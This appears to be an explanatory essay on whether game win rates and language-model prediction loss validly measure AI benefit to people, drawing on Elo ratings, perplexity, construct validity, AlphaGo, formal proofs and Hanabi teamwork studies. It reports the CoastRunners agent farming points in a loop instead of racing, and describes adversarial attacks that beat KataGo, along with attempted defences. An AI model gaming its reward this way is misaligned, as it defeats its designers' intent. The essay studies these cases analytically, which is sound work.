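# Are winning games and predicting words valid measures of AI success from a human perspective?

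## What do the two measures record, and what would make them valid?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to perceive, decide and act. Since the field began in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers have needed ways to tell whether one machine is better than another, and they have relied especially heavily on two. One is to have the system play a game and see whether it wins. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Ke Jie in 2017. The other is to hide the next word in a text and measure how much probability the system gave it. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT start their training on this prediction task.

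Both scores are easy to compute, and neither depends on anyone's taste, because the rules of chess determine who won and a model's predictions can be scored with arithmetic. But most people want a machine for something other than its chess results or next-word guesses, such as better health, learning something, or an enjoyable game. These goals are the targets, and a measurable quantity used in place of a target is a proxy. Whether winning and predicting are good proxies depends in large part on what the two scores record.

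### Winning

A win rate is the share of games a system wins against stated opponents under stated rules. The qualifications matter. Ninety per cent against beginners and ninety per cent against grandmasters are the same number, and a change in the time limit can move either. To compare players who have not faced the same opponents, chess federations use ratings, most often on the system of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master. Developers of game-playing programs have borrowed it. Each player has a rating R, and for a game between A and B the expected score for A is

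E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Suppose A has a rating of 2000 and B one of 1800. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. A should take about 76 points from a hundred games. After each game A's rating moves by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets the size of the step. With K at 32, A gains about 8 points for beating B and drops about 24 for losing, so an upset moves the ratings much more than an expected result does.

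The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction, so a rating describes a player's place within one pool and not an absolute amount of skill. Ratings also depend only on results, not on the style of play, the length of the game or the loser's experience. An expected score of 0.75 may mean three wins in every four games, or two wins and two draws.

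### Predicting

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in OpenAI's early model GPT-2. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) explains that the model's output is this whole set of probabilities, and that a separate step uses them to pick the token the user sees.

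*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) defines top-1 accuracy as the fraction of predictions in which the model gives its highest probability to the token that actually comes next. This is the intuitive measure, but the field has rarely used it. Serrano and colleagues give two reasons. First, some applications offer several suggestions, so ranking the right word second may be as good as ranking it first. Second, early models were wrong so often that their error rates were all close to 100 per cent, which made those rates little use for comparing models.

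Prediction loss is calculated from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of these probabilities over the text. A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one given a half adds 0.69, and one given one in a thousand adds 6.91. Perplexity is the exponential of this average and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Lower is better for both measures.

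In this example, two models receive the first word of the sentence "The kettle began to whistle" and predict the other four, with each word treated as one token. The probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Actual next token | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.0625 | 2.77 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| began | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
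| to | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| whistle | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average (prediction loss) | | 1.39 | | 1.94 |

Model A's perplexity is e^1.39, which is 4, and model B's is 6.9. Neither model ranked "kettle" first after "The". If model A also put 0.30 on "was" where the sentence has "began", then A's top pick is right for two tokens of four and B's for three. B is then more accurate, even though A has the lower loss. The first row accounts for the whole reversal, because the logarithm penalizes B's near-zero probability there so heavily that its lead on the other three words can't make up for it. B is the better choice for an autocomplete button that shows a single suggestion. A may well be safer when someone relies on the probabilities, for example to decide when to double-check.

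Such reversals do not seem typical. Shlegeris and colleagues tested three models on held-out text from the Pile, a large public collection, and the models ranked in the same order on both measures. From the smallest model to the largest, perplexity fell from 29.3 to 17.8 to 12.5, while top-1 accuracy rose from 48 to 55 to 58 per cent.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out when they come apart. They considered a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its loss is

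−a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

Choosing the model with the lower loss can mean rejecting the more accurate one. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time at a confidence of 0.75 has a loss of 0.51, while one that is right 85 per cent of the time at a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70. At that confidence, the second model would have to be right about 89 per cent of the time to match the first model's loss. Low confidence can also make the more accurate model's loss higher. A model with 90 per cent accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.43 for a model with 85 per cent accuracy and a confidence of 0.8.

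The same researchers checked how often this happens in a real training run. They trained a small model to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, saved a copy every 100 steps, and scored all the copies. On strings of the lengths used in training, lower loss went with higher accuracy almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.94, where −1 would be perfect). On strings of 128 digits, eight times longer than any in training, the correlation turned positive, so copies with worse loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. This is a toy task, picked because models of this type find it hard, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be in chatbots. But it is worrying that the effect appeared on strings longer than those in training, because people constantly put systems to uses that the training data did not cover.

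Averaging can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose a model copies a string of 1,000 digits and gives the right digit a probability of 0.999 every time but one, when it gives it 0.001. The copy is wrong, which may be expensive if the string was a bank transfer. Yet the average loss is 0.008 and the perplexity is 1.008, both nearly perfect. Veličković and colleagues proved that such cases must exist for a broad class of current models. If one of these models can copy some endlessly long string with complete certainty, there are other long strings that it gets wrong with an average loss as close to zero as one likes.

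### Three uses of one number

A score can be a training objective (the quantity that a training procedure pushes up or down), a way to compare systems, or evidence that people are better off. Much of the disagreement about games and prediction comes from confusing these uses.

Prediction loss is a very good training objective. Serrano and colleagues point out that it is differentiable, which means that calculus can work out which small change to each of the model's internal settings will lower it fastest. Top-1 accuracy lacks this property, because a tiny change to the settings usually leaves every top pick the same. The text also contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Winning is a similarly good objective, because a program can play millions of games against copies of itself (self-play), and each game ends in a clear result. A training objective only has to produce a useful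 system when the system is optimized for it, so the score itself need not mean anything to a user.

Game ratings can be compared only within the same pool of players, and perplexities only on the same text and, strictly, between models that split text into the same tokens. Perplexity is also misleading on text a model has already seen, because it can approach 1 through memory alone. Within these limits, both measures rank systems well at winning games or predicting words, but less reliably at anything else. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) compared perplexity with a test of factual accuracy built from Wikipedia and found that the two correlated highly across models. But a small lead in perplexity does not reliably indicate a lead in factual accuracy. GPT-J-6B had a better perplexity than OPT-66B, 7.4 against 7.6, but scored clearly lower on the factual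 test, 53.5 per cent against 57.7.

Showing that an AI system benefits people takes much more than a game win or a word-prediction score. Serrano and colleagues distinguish the capability people hope for, the narrower version researchers can measure, and the product somebody uses, with translation as their running example. Translation research commonly assumes that the text is newspaper-like prose and that the system translates one sentence at a time, with the whole sentence available in advance. A system that excels under those assumptions may be no help in subtitling a live broadcast. A product must also be reasonably fast, easy to use and unlikely to hurt anyone, and the research score doesn't measure any of these.

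So a falling loss can be an excellent reason to continue a training run and a fair reason to prefer one model to another, but by itself it is no reason to think that a patient will get better advice.

### Validity belongs to the inference

Psychologists ran into this problem with tests of people, because no instrument measures anxiety or mathematical ability directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word construct for an attribute that we postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. Their central point is that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." If people draw several conclusions from one score, some may be sound and others not.

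The evidence needed to validate a measure depends on the conclusion drawn from it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something he does care about. He should then look at how well the scores correlate with later work. If a test samples the behaviour that matters, its users have to show that the sample is fair. Validation is harder when no single outcome or sample settles the matter. Chess can fall into any of these cases, depending on the conclusion. A win rate is about as direct a sample as one could have of the ability to win chess games. Somebody who treats it as proof of a general ability to plan, or of being a good sparring partner for a twelve-year-old, needs different evidence.

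That evidence comes largely from patterns of correlation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores on two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either correlates with scores on a geography quiz. If all benchmarks correlate equally with one another, the scores may reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks rather than anything specific to mathematics.

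Validity also comes in degrees, and sometimes one can put bounds on it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on laboratory puzzles that call for creativity, the square, 36 per cent, is a tentative minimum for the share that does. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that the true share seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent. They also describe a check from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, which is to coach pupils for the test. If their schoolwork improves along with their scores, the test was measuring something real, and if only the scores improve, it was a poor measure of intellectual functioning. This check is relevant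 to AI because training a system on a score is a very intense form of coaching.

AI researchers do not routinely make such checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles contained any evidence of construct validity, even counting those whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured what users want. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

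### Whose objectives?

Even a valid measure of skill would not show whose purposes the skill serves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has made this the centre of his criticism of AI. He says the field's founders adopted an old idea of rationality and called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. He was still giving this account in February 2025, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell also defines a machine as beneficial to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives.

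Win rate and prediction loss both belong on the intelligent side of this contrast. Each records how well a system attains an objective that somebody wrote down for it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this way of working the standard model: people fix an objective and the machine optimises it. He grants that it has been increasingly successful. His complaint is that outside artificial settings we can hardly ever state what we want completely and correctly, so a more capable machine may simply get further with the wrong thing. Social media is his illustration. A system with the objective of maximising clicks can learn what people like, but it can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, and the better it is at this the worse for them. The slides assert this and offer no data, so it is best taken as a mechanism that could operate, whose actual size is another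 question. (His remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about our objectives and learn them from our behaviour.)

Russell allows that a fixed, known objective may be appropriate for artificial puzzles and games. This seems right about the rules of a game like Go, which define winning completely, but only half right about the players. Someone who plays for a close game or a lesson has an objective that the final score leaves out.

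The best defense of the two measures is that winning and predicting are hard to do well without abilities people value, even if people don't value winning or predicting in themselves. A strong opponent searches for every weakness, so it is difficult to bluff one's way to a high win rate against strong opponents. Past a certain point, predicting text well takes more than grammar. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the year in which the Declaration of Independence was signed, which takes factual knowledge to predict well, and another about how a boy felt on getting a present from his friends, which takes some common sense. They also report that as models reached lower perplexity, they did better on many other tasks, each scored by its own standard. A proxy also doesn't have to resemble its target. Cronbach and Meehl recall that a column of mercury bears no resemblance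 to the feeling of heat. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly matched how hot things felt, and later, with good reason, they trusted it over their own sense of heat.

The critic can accept all of that and still object. People came to trust the thermometer because its readings agreed with other observations over a long period, and then because a theory explained the agreement. A similar record for benefit to people would have to show what happened to them, and neither score contains that information. The link between score and benefit may hold for weak systems and fail for strong ones, hold on familiar material and fail elsewhere, or break down once developers optimise the score itself, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. A program that beats a child a hundred games in a row has a perfect win rate whether the child learned from the games or gave up chess. When the test text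 repeats a common falsehood, a model that assigns the falsehood a higher probability gets a lower loss.

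## What does winning a game show about an AI system?

Games suited AI researchers for practical reasons. They give a clear result, and their rules are fixed and short enough to program exactly, so a computer can play as many times as the budget allows. They also have strong human players with titles and rankings, so researchers can compare a program with people by challenging a champion instead of designing a new test. Computers solved draughts and noughts and crosses completely. Chess is too large to solve that way, but Deep Blue still beat Kasparov, leaving Go as the remaining challenge.

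Go is hard because there are so many ways a game can go. Dean (2026) estimates in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that a game lasts around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each. That makes 250^150, or roughly 10^360, possible lines of play. No computer can search them all, so a program has to work out which few are worth examining.

### How AlphaGo learned to win

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go professionals, four games to one. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) at Cornell University, describes AlphaGo as a combination of fairly standard parts.

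The first part was a neural network that DeepMind trained to imitate strong players, using about 30 million of their moves from an online server. The network took the board as input and gave a probability to every possible next move, and training raised the probability of the move the human had made. This is the same exercise as predicting the next word, with moves in place of words. On its own, imitation produced a poor player, which won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an older program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs.

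The network then trained by self-play, against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, an update made its moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost, regardless of whether a particular move was any good. A blunder in a won game therefore became more likely too, and good moves were favoured overall only because they preceded wins more often over very many games. After more than a million games, the network beat Pachi 85 per cent of the time.

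DeepMind then wanted a way to judge positions. The ideal measure would be the chance of winning from a position against the strongest possible opponent, but no data on that exist. As a proxy, the developers used the self-play network's chance of winning against itself. They had it play another 30 million games, took one position from each, and trained a second network, the value network, to predict the final result from that position.

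The last part was search, which ran during the match. At each turn AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations, extending the branches that looked promising or that it had barely explored. The imitation network supplied candidate moves, and the value network scored the resulting positions. To get a second estimate, AlphaGo also played some of those positions out to the end of the game, choosing moves by a faster, cruder method.

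Apart from what it learned from human games, AlphaGo learned only from whether it won each game it played. A win by half a point counted as much as a win by a large margin.

This narrowness has an advantage, as Move 37 of the second game against Lee illustrates. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AlphaGo researcher David Silver on the move. Players learn from childhood to play a move called the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some observers thought the operator had made a mistake. The imitation network estimated the chance of a strong human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. If DeepMind had trained the program on experts' ratings of its moves, this good move would probably have scored badly, but the final result gave credit for it.

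AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games, provides similar evidence. Silver recalls that over 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

### From winning at Go to doing anything else

Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton drew on results like these in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) to hypothesise that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that has to feed itself must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them, although nothing rewards it separately for perception, memory or social skill. On this view, a win is a good summary measure because it requires many abilities.

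The hypothesis depends heavily on the environment being "rich enough". A squirrel needs many abilities to live in a forest, but a system playing Go needs only those that help it win. So under the hypothesis, a win at Go is evidence of those abilities, chiefly judging positions and looking ahead under known rules. The hypothesis is also about which abilities will appear, not whether people should want the reward maximised.

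The other argument for the measure is that a game win led to useful scientific work. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) traces a long line of work back to AlphaGo's 2016 match. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says he knew the moment AlphaGo won that the technology was ready for scientific problems. The later work includes AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind used it to produce structures for all 200 million proteins known to science, and more than 3 million researchers use the resulting database. Other examples are AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, and AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms.

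Dean accepts some of these links but doubts that AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve drew on ideas from AlphaGo. The disagreement matters because AlphaFold is probably the largest benefit on the list. If Dean is right, the match may have given DeepMind the confidence to attempt protein folding, but that would not make skill at Go a measure of ability in biology.

The gains that Dean does trace to AlphaGo are smaller and easier to identify. MuZero, a successor that learns without being given the rules, improved one part of YouTube's video compression by about 4 per cent and the allocation of memory on chips by about the same. Versions specialised for one problem improved areas such as chip layout and sorting routines by 5 to 30 per cent. A 4 per cent improvement is valuable at YouTube's scale, but it falls far short of general intelligence.

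AlphaGo could only play Go, so DeepMind had to adapt its training method to each new problem. The match was therefore much better evidence about the method than about the range of things AlphaGo could do. The method seems to work best on problems that already resemble games, where a computer can try moves with little computation and score the result exactly. Hassabis's account lists only successes, so it is hard to tell from it how often the method fails on other problems.

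### When the win is a true theorem

Computer-checked proof is the strongest case for using winning as a measure. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes a theorem and the steps of its proof in a formal language, and the software checks each step against fixed rules of logic. An AI system can treat this as a game in which the position is whatever remains to be proved, each step is a move, and the system wins when nothing remains. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, worked this way. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

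In formal theorem proving, winning the game achieves the goal itself, because a finished proof establishes a true theorem. There are no opponents, so the result doesn't depend on an opponent's strength. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. But the statement they have to check is usually far shorter than the proof.

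In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks' work. That hypothesis implies the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and members of the Lean community compiled and checked it independently. People had not yet worked out why the proof works. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have started on a human-readable version.

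This is a very clear win, but its effect on people is a separate matter. Shortly before the Riemann proof, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics from nearly 60 institutions. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports the results. About 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and 9 per cent said more likely. About 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research, and 10 per cent felt more motivated. Among those asked about using AI in their research, 55 per cent disliked it and 31 per cent liked it.

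Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports the survey team's caveat that participation was voluntary and the sample is not representative. Unhappy people may have been more likely to answer, and some who intend to leave may stay. Part of the gloom is also about jobs, since 76 per cent expected tenured posts to become harder to get, which could happen even if everybody enjoyed the new mathematics.

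Other answers are harder to attribute to the job market. DeepTech reports that more than half of respondents would leave if research consisted only of digesting and explaining proofs by AI. Most said they chose mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, with solving problems third.

Mathematicians had in effect been using a win condition of their own. In a newspaper interview quoted by DeepTech, the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann says that until the end of August 2026 the central test for hiring and promotion was who had proved a theorem first. While only people could prove theorems, this was a reasonable proxy for understanding, because it is hard for a person to find a proof without understanding something new. Proofs are just as valid now that AI can find them, but finding one is no longer a reasonable proxy for understanding.

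Mathematicians disagree about how much has been lost. At an MIT panel described in Chu (2026), *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said, "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding." Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, think mathematicians should stop competing with machines at producing theorems and protect the human capacity to develop and communicate them. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, holds that mathematics is by definition a human practice and rejects the idea that only producing truths counts. If it were correct, Aougab argues, society should divide its mathematics budget by output, whether the producer was a person, a computer model or a plank of wood. The definition doesn't settle the matter, because an engineer who only needs a theorem to be true loses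 nothing when a machine proves it.

The unhappiness isn't universal either. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "for me personally, at this stage in my career". That qualification is important because the survey was of people just starting out. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors, and the reporter was surprised to find many of them optimistic. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 took a middle position. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives their recommendations that formal proof should supplement existing practice and that universities should change what they reward.

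### Scoring points without finishing the race

In Lean, the score matches the intended result almost exactly, but in many games the match is less close. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect racing ability and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

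The agent found a lagoon where it kept circling and knocking over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It did not finish the course, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

In terms of construct validity, the benchmark measured points, and OpenAI interpreted them as a measure of racing. That interpretation may have been sound for human players, who mostly want to finish, so their high scores would tend to come from decent races. An agent trained only on points has no such preference for finishing. As with proofs and understanding, the link between the score and racing well depended on who was playing.

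Google DeepMind (2020) explained the episode as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent rewards along the way because it is hard to learn from a single reward at the end. These rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based. Roughly, this means giving every situation a value, such as the distance covered along the course, then rewarding the agent when that value rises and penalising it when it falls. A boat that goes round in a circle returns to its starting value, so its rewards and penalties cancel out. AlphaGo's developers avoided the problem by rewarding only the final result, but this required a vast number of games.

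Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 stories of AI systems surprising their makers, argue that the same optimisation produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits. This seems right, so we can't tell a breakthrough from an exploit by surprise alone. Move 37 also looked like an error at first. It turned out well because the rules of Go define winning exactly, whereas the points in CoastRunners only roughly matched what the developers intended.

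### The weak player that beats the strongest program

Even where the rules define winning exactly, a win rate depends on the opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how much the opponent matters using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program, or adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not see the network's internal settings. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

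Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the outcome, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

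A new adversary exposed a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

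The adversary is nevertheless bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. Elo ratings can't represent these results, because they place all players on a single scale. Under the Elo formula, an expected score of 97.3 per cent would put the adversary 400 × log10(0.973/0.027), or about 620 points, above KataGo. The amateurs would be rated higher still, although KataGo would easily beat them.

People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional would practically never lose with that advantage.

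KataGo's developers began a repair in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other ideas. They trained KataGo over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the older type was causing the weakness. In the table, the first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. Each figure is for an adversary trained or retrained against that kind of target.

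| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
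| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 per cent once KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, though a different adversary won 42 per cent at that setting. Defending against any one fixed attack also takes little compute, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually remove the weakness, but none of their defences did. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, which a beginner can learn to defend against from a short explanation.

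How much this matters depends on what someone concludes from the win rate. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the flaw, and a hobbyist who wants a strong program to analyse games has lost very little. But beating every strong player it has met does not show that a system has no elementary weaknesses. Assuming otherwise would be dangerous for a system that hostile people will probe, or one where a single failure would be very serious. Go may be unusual, as Wang and colleagues concede. But Tseng and colleagues had picked it because it should have been easy to defend, since programs play it far better than any human and an attacker has few legal moves.

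### Games as tests of language models

Developers built AlphaGo and KataGo to play Go. Researchers also give games to general-purpose language models, often to learn something other than how well the models play. Google's Kaggle Game Arena, which opened in August 2025 with chess, has models play each other. Its makers give the traditional reason for using games, that the results are clear, and add that the test gets harder as the players improve. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 gives a system small, unfamiliar games without instructions and compares how efficiently the system and people work them out.

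Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two ways it uses games in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). In one, EBR-bench, a model plays the same long, campaign-style board game repeatedly to test whether it can learn from its own attempts without retraining. As of August 2026, models played tolerably from the start but improved little, if at all, with repetition. An ordinary win rate would hide this because it averages over all the games and ignores their order. The result matters beyond board games because safety tests before release can't put a ceiling on what a model will be able to do if it keeps learning afterwards.

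Epoch AI's other test uses puzzles, similar to chess puzzles, from a game it does not name. The secrecy makes it harder for a developer to coach a model for the test. Models have improved at the puzzles even though Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that anyone trained them on that game. Epoch AI takes the improvement as a sign that their reasoning carries over to unfamiliar material. It is less clear how far it carries over, especially to tasks whose results are hard to check. The puzzles are better evidence of general ability than a chess rating, though the inference rests partly on a guess about how developers trained their models.

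To judge whether AI can do somebody's job, Epoch AI turns to other kinds of tests. One is the Remote Labor Index, in which people grade an AI system's work on real projects from freelancing platforms against a human's work.

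## Is the strongest player the best partner or teacher for people?

A match against a champion tests a program as an opponent. Many people would rather have it as a partner, or as a coach that helps them play better. Researchers have tested whether the strongest program is also the best in those roles, mainly in chess and the card game Hanabi.

### A game that breeds private codes

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one pile per colour in ascending order. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Discarding earns a token back. The game ends after three misplayed cards or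 shortly after the deck runs out, and the score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, at most 25.

Because hints are scarce, good players read more into them than their literal content. If your partner points out a single red card, they probably mean that you can play it now. People who play together often settle on conventions like this, and so do two copies of a program in self-play, the method that made AlphaGo strong. But self-play does not ensure that anyone else can understand the conventions. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, formed teams of learned programs from separate training runs, and these teams scored only slightly more than zero.

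*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects the published two-player scores. The table includes three of the learned programs. SAD learned through self-play, and a second version was also trained to predict whether each card was playable, safe to discard or still unknown. Other-Play's developers shuffled the colours between partners during training to try to prevent private codes, because a code that gives red a special meaning then stops working.

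| Program | Average score with a copy of itself | With programs it had not trained with | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The three are equally good by the measure in the first column. Testing conditions varied between the original papers, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 9.2 and 15.8 is large.

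### Equal scores, unequal partners

Other-Play had the best published score with people, so Siu and colleagues expected people to like it. They compared it with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each, in varying order and without knowing which was which.

The scores did not differ significantly, but people favoured SmartBot over Other-Play on seven of eight comparison questions, including which partner they preferred, trusted and understood. They were divided on the eighth, about which partner took more mental effort, but several people found Other-Play undemanding only once they had given up on cooperating with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

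Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. This fits the idea of private codes, since experienced players have more expectations for a strange partner to violate. Other-Play's training doesn't remove every private code. In some versions, a colour hint means the partner should discard their fifth card, which no human would guess.

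With 29 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in score. It also tested only one learned program and one hand-written one, so it couldn't show whether people dislike learned partners in general or just this one.

### What 241 players liked

The same group later ran a study with more programs and more people. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) used eight programs: one that moved at random, two with hand-written rules and five that had learned to play. Each pair of programs first played 125 games together so the researchers could measure how each one behaves. Then 241 people each played four games with one program and four with another, and the first game in each set was practice. After each set, they rated their partner on teamwork, understanding, trust and predictability, and the researchers added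 up the answers to get a teamwork rating out of 35.

The table shows how several properties correlate with that rating. The random program is so unlike the others that the researchers calculated everything with and without it.

| Property | All eight programs | Without the random one |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the person and program together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Program's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
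| Program's score with separately trained versions of itself (learned programs only) | – | 0.23 |
| Program's score with unrelated programs | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the program's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's action is tied to the partner's next one | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often it discards a card that hints have shown to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

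In the first row, the team's score accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in ratings (0.35 squared) when the random program is included and 4 per cent when it is excluded. Hanabi players can't chat or see each other's faces, so one would expect the score to matter more here than in most kinds of teamwork.

It is harder to say what matters instead. The variety of a program's actions looks promising at 0.30, but the random program has the most varied actions and the worst rating, so variety can't be good in itself. The researchers fitted a curve instead of a straight line for the tie between one player's action and the next, which tends to produce a higher figure. In every row except the first, each program has a single value for the property, so however many people take part, the comparison rests on at most eight programs, and on only five in the row that covers learned programs alone.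 The programs also differ in many ways at once.

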